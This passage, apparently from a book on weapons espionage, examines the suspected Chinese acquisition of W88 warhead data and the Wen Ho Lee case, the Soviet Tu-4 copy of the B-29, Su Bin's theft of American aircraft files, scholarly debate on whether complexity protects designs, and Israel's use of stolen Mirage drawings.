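By the 1990s China had the expertise that Libya lacked. It had exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a two-stage hydrogen bomb a little over two years later, and by July 1996 it had carried out 45 nuclear tests. A country with that much experience can make good use of a stolen warhead design, but it may also reach a similar design on its own. When American officials suspected that China had obtained design secrets of the W88, the most advanced warhead in the US arsenal, they found it very hard to tell whether China had stolen them or worked them out independently.

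### What a compact warhead is for

A thermonuclear warhead like the W88 uses a fission explosion to set off a second, larger explosion. According to the physicist Richard Garwin in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, the W88 has a yield of about 500 kilotons, some 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, yet fits inside a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches wide at the base. The cone, called a reentry vehicle, protects the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The US Navy carries W88s on its submarines' Trident II missiles.

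In the 1990s China had about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, each in a fixed silo and carrying one warhead of several megatons. An enemy who knew where the silos were might destroy the missiles before China could fire them. Missiles on trucks or submarines are much harder to find, but they can lift less. *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), gives a payload of about 3,200 kilograms for the silo-based DF-5 and only 700 for the DF-31, a mobile missile then in development. The DF-31 therefore needed a fairly light warhead. Light warheads would also let a large missile carry several and aim each at a different target, a capability known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles).

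### From nuclear tests to a Chinese document

American suspicions began with a series of Chinese nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, which seemed intended to develop smaller and lighter warheads. The fullest public accusation is *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), from the House Select Committee chaired by Representative Chris Cox, usually called the Cox Committee. The committee's report says the tests started a debate inside the U.S. government about whether China was using stolen designs.

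In 1995 a "walk-in", an informant who volunteers, approached the CIA outside China and handed over an official Chinese document marked "Secret". The Congressional Research Service's *China* dates the document to 1988. It contained design information on the W88 and technical information on five other American warheads. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant.

Nobody has explained why China would reveal its own spying, though the Congressional Research Service lists several theories. China may have wanted to make its nuclear deterrent look more impressive, to set off a disruptive spy hunt in America, or to cast suspicion on Chinese students there so that they would return home. It may also have released the document by mistake, or a rival of China may have planted it. If the document was genuine, its contents matter more than the motive. Wolfgang Panofsky,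 the physicist who wrote the nuclear part of the Stanford critique, accepted that a genuine document containing classified W88 data would prove that China had obtained such data. It would not prove who had supplied the data or whether Chinese designers had used them.

The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, asked a panel of experts to examine the evidence, including scientists who had designed and tested dozens of warheads. In September 1995 the panel agreed on nine carefully worded points. *The Predicate*, a chapter of a later Department of Justice review by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, summarizes their conclusions. The panel found that somebody had compromised classified American data, and that the data had helped China by showing what was achievable and which approaches to avoid. It also found that China might have made its advances by itself. These conclusions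 are compatible, since a country can possess stolen data and still design its own warhead.

The FBI never received the nine points. On 31 October 1995, officials from the Department of Energy's intelligence office briefed the bureau with no weapons designer present and presented their own view as the panel's. Censors removed the exact wording from the public version of the Bellows review. FAS (2001) calls the review "a case study in how not to conduct a counterintelligence investigation".

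The FBI did have warnings. In August 1995 an agent reported, at second hand, that experts at Livermore and the CIA thought China could have obtained the information without help, while those at Los Alamos disagreed. In October he reported a rough consensus that China's doing so without help was possible but not probable, and that the leak could have come from any of several organizations. Nobody at the bureau followed up on either message.

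### The search for a source and the Wen Ho Lee case

The inaccurate briefing made the pool of suspects far too small. The information in the Chinese document had circulated among Navy offices, contractors and other parts of the Department of Energy, but investigators concentrated on Los Alamos. The department's inquiry began with a broad list of possible suspects, but editing turned its report into what the Department of Justice review calls "a virtual indictment" of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and his wife Sylvia. The FBI opened a full investigation two days after it received the report in May 1996. In July the CIA issued a warning about the walk-in's document and the FBI suspended the case, but it resumed in August when the Department of Energy stood by its conclusions. The FBI began to see that it had spent "years investigating the wrong crime" only in March 1999, when agents happened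 to speak to a member of the original panel.

Lee, who was born in Taiwan, worked on the computer codes that simulate thermonuclear explosions. He had come to the FBI's attention in 1982 when he telephoned a Livermore scientist suspected of passing neutron bomb secrets to China. Lee then helped the bureau with that case, and he passed a polygraph test in 1984. In December 1998 he disclosed that two Chinese weapons scientists had come to his hotel room during an approved trip to China in 1988 and asked him about a feature of warheads. He said he had not answered, and had kept quiet about their visit because he feared getting into trouble.

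This was a good reason to investigate Lee but weak evidence that he had passed on the W88 data. The investigation was poor. According to the executive summary of the Department of Justice review, it was the lowest priority in the FBI Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence program for long periods. The FBI at first wanted Lee to keep his access to weapons secrets so that he would not realize he was a suspect. In August 1997, the FBI director told the Department of Energy that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave Lee in place, but the department did not restrict his access until December 1998. If Lee was a spy, he could have taken secrets for more than two years while under investigation.

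In early 1999 newspapers reported the alleged theft. FBI agents interrogated Lee on 7 March and made threatening references to electrocution, and Los Alamos fired him the next day. By then, a search of his office had shown that he had copied simulation codes from the classified computer system to an unsecured one. Investigators found that he had also put files on ten portable tapes, seven of which were missing. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information but did not accuse him of giving anything to a foreign government.

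Lee spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, much of it in solitary confinement, while the case against him weakened. Prosecutors had described the files as the "crown jewels" of American weapons science, but John Richter, a leading weapons expert, testified that 99 percent of the information was publicly available. Lee's lawyers showed that the government had classified the files as secret or confidential only after he was fired. An FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony that had made Lee look deceptive. On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defense information, and the judge sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. The judge apologized to him and said senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation".

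Lee said he had made the tapes as backups and thrown them away. FBI agents searched a landfill but reportedly could not find them, so nobody can rule out that someone else obtained the files. But Lee made the tapes between 1993 and 1997, so they cannot have been the source of a document written in 1988, and any leak from them would have been a separate one.

Lee believed that investigators had made him a scapegoat because he was the only Asian American in his division. The Bellows review found no merit in the allegations of racial bias in his selection, but found that the Department of Energy's report had misled the FBI about how strong the case against him was.

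By November 1999 the FBI had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organizations that assembled the weapon, possibly Sandia laboratory, Lockheed Martin or the Navy. In 2000 the inquiry shifted to the Pentagon and its contractors. Translators had been working through 13,000 pages of secret Chinese papers, and intelligence agencies now thought China had acquired more classified information about missiles, including heat shields, than about warheads. The Congressional Research Service's account, updated in 2006, mentions nobody charged with passing the W88 data to China.

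Prosecutors won one conviction in a related case. In 1997 Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted telling Chinese scientists in 1985 about classified work that used lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. The government had declassified the work in 1993, and Lee received a year in a halfway house. His confession proves that China got secrets from an American weapons scientist, but it has no known connection with the W88.

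### Three readings of the evidence

In early 1999 the CIA's director appointed Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer, to lead a damage assessment, an official study of what China had taken and how useful it was. Walpole's team included weapons designers as well as intelligence analysts. An outside panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the work and agreed with it. The CIA released the public findings in its *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) on 21 April, a month before the declassified Cox report came out. The Stanford critique followed in December.

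| Question | Cox Committee | CIA damage assessment | Johnston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did China obtain? | Classified information on seven warheads, including design information on the most advanced | Basic design information on several reentry vehicles, including the Trident II's; blueprints unknown | Perhaps classified W88 data, but the public evidence does not show how much |
| How much did it help? | It saved years of effort | It "probably accelerated" the program | Nobody can judge |
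| What had China done with it by 1999? | Tested a new generation of warheads | Deployed no new nuclear weapons | Tested a device possibly similar in principle, but larger than the W88 |
| What might follow? | Small warheads on mobile missiles, and MIRVs if China wanted them | Possible help with a MIRV for a mobile missile | Little effect on US security |

The damage assessment states as fact that China "obtained by espionage classified US nuclear weapons information", but says only that this "probably accelerated its program to develop future nuclear weapons". It could not establish by how much. China also learned from conferences, publications, leaks to the press, declassified documents, contact with foreign scientists and its own research, and the assessment concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined". By April 1999 the Chinese collection effort had produced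 no "apparent modernization of their deployed strategic force" and no new nuclear weapons deployment.

The Cox Committee was more confident, though its investigation was thinner. *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, by John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, says that the committee learned of the W88 case only in mid-October 1998 and held two hearings on it before finishing that December. It did not check its witnesses' testimony with weapons experts at the laboratories. Spratt also gives a narrower list of losses. According to the intelligence agencies, China had design information on only two warheads, the W88 and an older neutron warhead, the W70. On four others it had classified details such as the ratio of weight to yield, from which a designer can learn what is possible but not how to achieve it.

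The committee claimed that the thefts had saved China "years of effort and resources", but conceded in its report that the acceleration was hard to assess "because so much is unknown". Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied to the Stanford critics that the important findings rested almost entirely on classified information. That is a fair answer to outsiders who had seen only the public version, but a much weaker one to the damage assessment, because Walpole's team had access to the secret evidence and still reached a more cautious conclusion. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also reviewed the affair and preferred the damage assessment both to the view that China had learned very little and to the view that it had nearly duplicated the W88.

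Garwin thought China would not copy the W88 even if it had every detail. The narrow cone exists mainly for accuracy, which matters for destroying enemy silos but hardly at all for threatening cities. It also forces the designer to fit the warhead into a very awkward space. China would also have had to reproduce the electronics and other equipment, and then test the result. The Cox Committee expected Chinese designers to borrow elements of the American warheads, but did not claim that China would build a replica. Panofsky agreed that the designers might use some of the same principles.

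Panofsky put too much weight on testing, however. He found it hard to believe that China would deploy a new generation of warheads, because it had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and new designs are extremely difficult without tests. But China had completed its tests before it signed, and it could still deploy a warhead it had already tested.

There is also evidence that China did much of the work alone. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist, met Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s. He reported that they claimed to have begun research on small warheads in the 1970s, but to have been held back by a lack of supercomputers until a successful test on 25 September 1992. The Chinese scientists had the same reason as Yulii Khariton to play down any help from spies. But a program that began in the 1970s could have made progress on its own and also picked up useful hints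 in the 1980s, which is close to what the American panel concluded in 1995.

### What China has deployed since

The 1999 forecasts had mixed success. The Cox Committee thought China might deploy the DF-31 as early as 2002, but it entered service only around 2006. The damage assessment said China had long been technically able to put multiple warheads on its silo-based DF-5s, and China later did so on some of them. Panofsky expected the number of Chinese missiles able to reach the United States, then about twenty, to double at most within a decade.

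The large expansion came much later. In 2021 researchers using satellite images found three fields of new missile silos. The War Zone's *A Guide to China’s Growing Long-Range Nuclear Missile Arsenal* counts 120 silos near Yumen, 110 near Hami and around 90 near Ordos, and notes China might leave some of them empty. The Cipher Brief's *Beijing’s Rare Disclosure on DF-5B Missile Signals Shift in Nuclear Messaging* puts the total number of new silos at close to 350. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had about 600 warheads, with more in production. Most are probably in storage. Kristensen (2026) thinks about 34 might have been on missiles in January 2026, but says there is considerable uncertainty about this figure.

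China now has the mobile missiles and multiple warheads that the Cox Committee worried about, and both depend on fairly compact warheads. This expansion does not prove the committee right, because the committee and its critics agreed that China was capable of developing such weapons. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, so its newer warheads probably rest on designs that it had tested by then. Those tests are the ones that first aroused suspicion, and deploying the resulting warheads does not show where the designers got their ideas.

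The size of the arsenal is even weaker evidence. China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2019, over thirty years after the document that mentioned the W88, and the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Building that many takes money, factories and fissile material, which a stolen design does not supply. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that the size and shape of the force since the 1960s have depended on which country Chinese leaders saw as their main adversary.

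The weight of China's earlier warheads would be better evidence, but nobody outside China knows it. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites an estimate by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis that Chinese warheads developed by about 1990 weighed about 500 kilograms and yielded hundreds of kilotons. The institute thinks this understates China's progress, and points to a 2026 book by Hui Zhang that draws on Chinese testing data. A 500-kilogram warhead would already have been light enough for the DF-31 to carry, which suggests China did not need a design as refined as the W88. But intelligence agencies date the loss of the W88 information to between 1984 and 1988, early enough for the information to have influenced a warhead finished around 1990.

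Historians would need the Chinese designers' records to settle the question. In the Soviet case, they eventually had Kurchatov's written evaluations of the stolen material and Khariton's admission that the first Soviet bomb was a copy. The Chinese government denied the Cox Committee's charges in July 1999 and said it had mastered the neutron bomb and warhead miniaturization on its own.

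## Stolen aircraft data and the difficulty of copying complex machines

A copied aircraft is easier to recognize than a copied warhead because aircraft fly in public. Three large bombers flew over an air show in Moscow on 3 August 1947. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), Western observers hoped these were American B-29s that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Union during the war. Then a passenger version flew past, and the observers had to accept that the Soviets were building their own.

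### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War, and its program cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union asked for 120 B-29s as wartime aid and got none, but starting in July 1944, four came down in the Soviet Far East. The Soviets were not yet at war with Japan, so they interned the crews and later let them leave secretly through Iran. They kept the aircraft, one of which had crashed.

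In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. According to FAS, Tupolev's bureau had been developing a similar bomber, which the government dropped in favor of the copy. His engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second for reference and flew a third. They weighed, measured and photographed every piece, worked out what it was made of, and produced thousands of drawings.

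American parts were measured in inches, and Soviet mills could not roll aluminum sheet to American dimensions. For each part, the engineers had to decide whether to use slightly thicker or thinner metal without making the whole aircraft too heavy. They kept its weight within one percent of the target. Hundreds of factories and dozens of research institutes took part, and workers at the first assembly plant worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Strong management also helped the project succeed, according to research reported by CBS News.

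Stalin demanded an exact copy because a change to one part could force changes to others. Tupolev also knew that Beria might treat any change as treason. The secret police had arrested Tupolev in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany. The engineers eventually fitted Soviet cannon and a Soviet engine, though. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under license for years, so a suitable engine already existed. They had much less experience with the remote-controlled guns, which were aimed by analog computers.

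The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, just under two years after Stalin's order. By 1950 Soviet regiments had more than 270, and in October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped the first Soviet atomic bomb released from an aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union would have been unable to deliver its nuclear weapons for many years. The project also taught the entire Soviet aircraft industry modern methods, which may have been worth more than the bomber.

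But the Soviets had copied an aircraft that first flew in 1942. In the same month as that bomb drop, MiG-15 jets over Korea shot down so many B-29s that the US Air Force stopped flying them by day. The Tu-4 would have been just as vulnerable.

### What Su Bin and his partners took

Tupolev had whole aircraft to measure, but China's best-documented thefts from American aircraft makers were of computer files. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, dealt in aerospace equipment and knew the field well. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted conspiring with two people in China from October 2008. One of them gained access to companies' computers and sent Su lists of the files there. Su chose which ones to steal, translated some into Chinese and helped write reports on their value. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired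 to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* identifies his partners as Chinese military officers and the reports' intended reader as the Second Department of the General Staff, which handled military intelligence.

Su assessed these files roughly as Igor Kurchatov had assessed the stolen reports on the bomb. In January 2010 he went through a 1,467-page list of files on the C-17, a Boeing military transport, and highlighted 146 files and folders. He also showed stolen C-17 material to experts in China and, unlike Kurchatov, hoped to sell what he had.

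Canadian authorities arrested Su in July 2014. He pleaded guilty in March 2016 to one count of conspiracy, and in return prosecutors dropped other charges, including theft of trade secrets. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the evidence of what he took, and the details come from his own admissions and from sworn statements. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016).

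Prosecutors relied on seven C-17 technical orders, or official military manuals, including a flight manual for the aircraft's mission computer. Prosecutors estimated that the seven had cost about $1.9 million to write, while a defense expert who had not seen them estimated about $740,000. Boeing's servers also held the detailed files needed to make the C-17's components, but the public filings do not show how many of them the officers copied.

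The F-22 and F-35 are American stealth fighters, whose shape and materials make them hard to detect by radar. One of the officers sent Su photographs of a training presentation on the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the F-22. The engineer who wrote the presentation testified that a reader could use it to reverse-engineer much of the work on the launcher. Su also sent his partner a partly translated copy of the F-35's flight test plan, which had taken Lockheed Martin's staff almost 60,000 hours to write. It set out how many aircraft, flights and hours the tests would need, and how the engineers would test each component. Such a plan could save another country a lot of work in planning its own tests, but it does not explain how to build the aircraft.

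News reports give much larger figures. The Register (2016) mentions 630,000 files (65 gigabytes) on the C-17 and 220 megabytes of data on the F-22. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, a museum's history of the Tu-4, says that China apparently downloaded a great deal of information on the F-35 in 2007.

| Aircraft | Su's admissions or sworn evidence | Claims and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| C-17 | Files that Su had chosen; seven technical manuals | 85,000 files, or 630,000 |
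| F-22 | Photographs of a presentation on the missile launcher | 220 megabytes |
| F-35 | The flight test plan | A large download in 2007 |

Both totals for the C-17 come from the hackers, and one is more than seven times the other. The hackers may have been counting different things, but they also had a motive to exaggerate, because one of their reports asked for support to continue the work.

The group had access to Boeing's network for three years before anyone noticed, according to a book by the journalist Jim Sciutto that OODA Loop quotes.

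China's large transport, the Y-20, looks much like the C-17. AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) reports that Su's data has been credited with helping its designers. Business Insider calls this both likely and unclear, and notes that China denies stealing American technology for its weapons. The Y-20 first flew in January 2013, three years after Su marked up his list. By early 2010 its designers had probably settled its general shape, though the files could still have helped them with components and testing.

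### Why complexity may protect a design

Su wrote that the stolen data would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli say they think it is no longer that easy. They challenge the common view that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes. Copying is an advantage only if it is cheaper and faster than inventing. They argue that this requires the copier to acquire the necessary skills and equipment fairly easily, and the knowledge itself to spread easily. Growing complexity makes both harder.

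A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s had about 300,000. Any two components may interfere with each other, and n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 components form about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 form about 45 billion. The number of pairs grows with the square of n, not "exponentially" as Gilli and Gilli put it. In most pairs, the two components never affect each other, but the number of things that can go wrong still grows much faster than the number of parts.

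Software also makes modern aircraft harder to copy. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. The margin for error has shrunk too. Three screw heads less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to evade radar. Much of the knowledge is tacit, and it is spread among more people. Fuchs could carry much of the plutonium bomb's design in his head, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and no single defector could bring more than a fraction of what they knew.

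The physics of stealth was never much of a secret. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that in 1962 a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections. Russia and China also examined an American F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999. Twenty years later, neither country had matched American stealth technology.

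Another of Gilli and Gilli's examples is less convincing than it looks, because a country that steals a design may be able to buy the equipment needed to build it. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, helped the Soviet Union learn how to make quieter submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s, however, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets better machines, in breach of Western export controls.

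### The Dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli test their theory on two rising powers by comparing Germany's attempt to match the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22 a century later. *Dreadnought*, commissioned in 1906, was fast, carried a main battery of big guns, and made older battleships obsolete.

| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
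|---|---|---|
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Access to foreign knowledge | Limited, and at first the navy ignored it | Extensive |
| Military spending | Doubled, 1890–1916 | $23 billion in 1991, $228 billion in 2017 |
| Outcome, according to Gilli and Gilli | Comparable ships in three to five years | J-20 fighter in service in 2017, but inferior |

Germany succeeded even though Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval program, had obstructed research on turbines and preferred smaller guns. The steelmaker Krupp could apply what it already knew, and its six-inch armor protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. China had foreign partners, spies and far more money, yet Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 had weak engines, immature software and design flaws that made it easier to detect. According to one report they cite, Chinese engines in the J-11, a copy of a Russian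 fighter, at one point needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian original.

The Soviets had avoided this problem with the Tu-4 because they had their own engine, which came out of years of building American engines under license. China spent about $22 billion on an engine for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. One of the engines meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015.

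Gilli and Gilli also conclude that copying saved China little time or money. The J-20 and the F-22 each took about twenty years to develop. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but those prices imply 16 to 30 percent. Even the corrected figure is weak evidence of how much espionage saved, since Chinese wages and accounting differ from American ones.

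The paper also cites the cost of restarting F-22 production, which ended in 2011. Six years later, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost about $10 billion, even though the United States had designed the aircraft. This is good evidence that drawings alone are not enough to set up a production line, though a large state could afford $10 billion.

The scholars they criticized included Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, who had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article, and *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) contains their reply and the Gillis' answer. On commercial technology, the Gillis had already argued in the original article that fighting at supersonic speed or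 hiding from radar makes demands that no civilian product has to meet, and that even a state with good commercial robots or AI must learn by trial and error how to fit them into a weapon. This is convincing for a stealth fighter but much less so for a cheap drone, which can be useful without being refined.

Another weakness of the comparison is that China may not have wanted an aircraft like the F-22. The J-20 is larger and seems better suited to long flights over the Pacific, so some of what Gilli and Gilli call poor design may reflect a different purpose. For instance, the small wings near its nose make it easier to see on radar but help to control it.

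The other is that nobody knows how much useful data Chinese designers had. Gilli and Gilli write that in 2007, 2009 and 2011 hackers took about fifty terabytes from Pentagon servers, including the designs and blueprints of stealth fighters. The Su Bin case establishes only narrow thefts, and they came late. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, nine months after Su received the photographs of the F-22's launcher and more than a year before he forwarded the F-35's test plan. If the designers received little before they settled the J-20's shape, we cannot tell from its flaws how much a complete set of stolen blueprints would have helped.

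### China's stealth fighters since 2019

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not catch up quickly or cheaply by copying, though they did not predict that it would fail. They were pessimistic about its engines, and quoted an anonymous source who saw "no fundamental solution" to the problems of the engine intended for the J-20.

China found at least a workable substitute within a few years. At the 2021 air show in Zhuhai, J-20s flew with Chinese WS-10 engines instead of Russian ones. In 2023, photographs appeared to show a J-20 flying with two WS-15s, the more powerful engine its designers had originally wanted. China does not publish figures on how long either engine lasts between overhauls, so outsiders can't tell how much of the old reliability problem remains.

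Production also grew, and by 2025 outside analysts estimated that China had built around 300 J-20s. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s in total. In November 2024 China displayed a land-based version of a second stealth fighter, the J-35, at Zhuhai. In September 2025 state media showed the naval version taking off from the aircraft carrier *Fujian* by electromagnetic catapult. The United States has built far more F-35s than China has built stealth fighters of any kind, but China now has two types in series production.

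In December 2024 people in Chengdu and Shenyang filmed two new tailless combat aircraft, which outsiders call the J-36 and the J-50. No American fighter in service is tailless, and the US Air Force didn't choose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47, until March 2025. Chinese designers may have drawn on stolen American studies, but they can't have copied a finished American aircraft as Tupolev did.

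The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* goes further, claiming that China has caught up with the West or even passed it. It begins with Pakistan's claims to have shot down Indian aircraft in May 2025. Pakistan was flying Chinese-made J-10C fighters, and India later admitted losing aircraft but didn't say how many. The fighting suggests that Chinese radars and missiles work well, which is evidence against the view that China was far behind in electronics. It provides little evidence about Chinese stealth technology, because the J-10C is not a stealth aircraft.

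The 2019 article was therefore too pessimistic about Chinese engines, and its judgment that American weapons were largely unrivaled has not held up well. Its central claim has held up better, since China needed about twenty years and a great deal of money to get the J-20 into service and had to work through engine trouble much as other countries had. Gilli and Gilli stressed that the leader keeps its advantage because experience is hard to steal. They gave less attention to how fast a persistent follower can gain its own experience by continuing to build aircraft.

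### What made the difference

MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) contrasts a Chinese strategy of absorbing other countries' technology with an American one of developing new technology at home, though it adds that the Pentagon increasingly absorbs commercial products. Absorbing technology includes much more than theft. Russian experts trained Chinese workers on the job as part of a deal that licensed China to assemble Su-27 fighters. Israel supplied know-how for an earlier generation of Chinese fighters, China bought engines and radars abroad to study them, and Western aerospace firms set up joint ventures in China.

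Gilli and Gilli report that China also recruited engineers and scientists who had worked for Western aerospace organizations. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, applied to Chinese state programs that recruit experts from abroad. He later stole trade secrets from his American employer and was sentenced to nearly four years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. His case does not prove that any Chinese weapon benefited from the theft.

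Engines are the best case for separating these influences. Chinese intelligence wanted foreign engine technology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* reports that an American court sentenced the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun to 20 years for trying to steal secrets from aviation companies including GE Aviation. But nothing in the public record of the Su case concerns fighter engines, and Chinese engines improved gradually, after years of heavy spending and many failures. That pattern fits investment, practice and legal foreign training better than a sudden gain from stolen files.

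Stolen drawings could explain why China's J-20 looks like the American F-22, but so could the need to scatter the same radar waves, or the photographs of the F-22 that were public long before the J-20 flew. Spying most likely spared Chinese designers some failed designs and helped them plan tests, but money, foreign training and some twenty years of continuous work probably helped them more.

### Using data without copying the aircraft

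A state can use stolen aircraft data without building a similar aircraft. The F-35's test plan described how engineers would find the limits of the aircraft's performance, which interests anyone who may have to fight it. A country that learns those limits can adjust its radars, missiles or tactics. Gilli and Gilli set this use aside because countermeasures only cancel an enemy's advantage and do not give a country the same weapon, but losing that advantage would still harm the country that paid for the F-35.

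Gong's theft could have been useful in this way. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secret Technology Designed for Missile Launch*, the stolen technology included sensors that help American fighters detect and evade heat-seeking missiles. An engineer who understands such a sensor may be able to design a missile the sensor would fail to detect. The technology was also meant to detect nuclear missile launches and track hypersonic missiles, so the data might have shown an enemy what American satellites could detect.

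The stolen data also has commercial uses. The F-35 plan reflected Lockheed Martin's decisions about cost, staffing and schedule, which a rival could exploit when bidding for contracts. Su, who traded in aerospace equipment, put prices on categories of C-17 files, though he said he never earned anything from them.

No public evidence shows that China has used stolen data to defeat an American aircraft. A state may display a copied bomber at an air show, but it has strong reason to hide a weakness it has found in an enemy's fighter until it needs to exploit it.

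## Espionage between allies

The Soviet Union was an American ally while its spies were taking secrets out of Los Alamos. That alliance was uneasy and ended soon after the war, but governments on much better terms have also spied on each other's weapons programs. A state whose allies will not sell it a fighter or help it with a reactor may steal the technology it needs. Allies also spy to check what they have told each other and to compete for export orders. *Economic Espionage* (Cooper, 1996), a statement to the Senate from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), described an unnamed ally whose own forces bought too few weapons to keep its arms makers in business. The country had to export, and it stole American technology so that its weapons could compete with American ones.

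An alliance makes this kind of spying easier. Allied engineers visit each other's plants, build equipment under license and work on joint projects, so a spy may start with an invitation and a good reason to ask questions. Security officers tend to concentrate on hostile countries. A government that discovers a theft may keep quiet about it because it could lose a useful partner in an open quarrel.

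### The Mirage drawings

France imposed an arms embargo on Israel after the Six-Day War of 1967 and tightened it in January 1969. The embargo denied Israel 50 Mirage 5 fighters it had ordered and French support for the older Mirages it already flew. Switzerland also flew Mirages, and the Sulzer company in Winterthur built their engines under a French license. Sulzer therefore had full instructions for making the engines, and France could not control who saw those instructions.

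Alfred Frauenknecht, a senior engineer at Sulzer, sold these papers to Israel. According to JTA's *Swiss Oust Israeli Aide for Connection with Alleged Theft of Mirage Plans*, the Swiss attorney general said that Frauenknecht had packed blueprints, models and tooling instructions into 20 crates and smuggled them across the Rhine by barge to Israeli agents in West Germany. NZPA-Reuter's *Mirage Plans* reports that he took about 200,000 documents weighing more than two tons and was paid 85,000 Swiss francs, while JTA's *Frauenknecht Gets 4 1/2 Years at Hard Labor* gives the payment as 860,000 francs, or $200,000. The higher figure is more likely, since it matches the dollar sum the attorney general announced after the arrest.

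The evidence against Frauenknecht is very strong because he confessed to supplying the plans and disputed only whether he had broken the law. JTA's *Attorney Calls for Frauenknecht's Acquittal* reports that his lawyer argued that the duty to help a person in danger also applies to states. Frauenknecht, who was not Jewish, told the court that he had felt a moral duty to help Jews after the 1967 war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alfred Frauenknecht; Convicted of Selling Jet Secrets to Israel* (1991). In April 1971 the court convicted him of economic espionage and treason. It accepted that greed had not driven him but found that he had still been interested in getting rich.

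It is harder to trace how the stolen drawings contributed to an actual aircraft. Israel built its own version of the Mirage 5, called the Nesher, and its air force received the first one in May 1971, a month after the verdict. By February 1974 it had 51 fighters and 10 trainers. Frauenknecht's papers covered the engine, and accounts disagree about where the rest came from. Israel officially said it had obtained a complete set of drawings before the embargo. Some aviation writers think the French manufacturer, Dassault, quietly supplied tools and parts through an American company, and others think the French air force shipped 50 complete aircraft in crates. If the last story is true, Israel needed the stolen papers much less than the trial suggested.

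If Israel did build the engines itself, it was unusually well prepared. Its air force had flown Mirages since 1962, so it had engines to take apart and mechanics who knew them, and the Swiss papers included instructions for the tools. JTA's *Israelis Say Swiss Government Has Made No Approaches on Alleged Theft* dates the theft to the year before the arrest, which means 1968, so the first Nesher followed within about three years. But the advantage was brief, since Nesher production ended in 1974 and Israel's next fighter, the Kfir, used an American engine.

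### Israel's scientific intelligence bureau

Israel had a special organization for collecting foreign technology, the Bureau of Scientific Liaison, known by its Hebrew acronym LAKAM. American investigators believed that the science attachés at Israel's embassy in Washington, whose diplomatic job was to deal with scientists, belonged to it.

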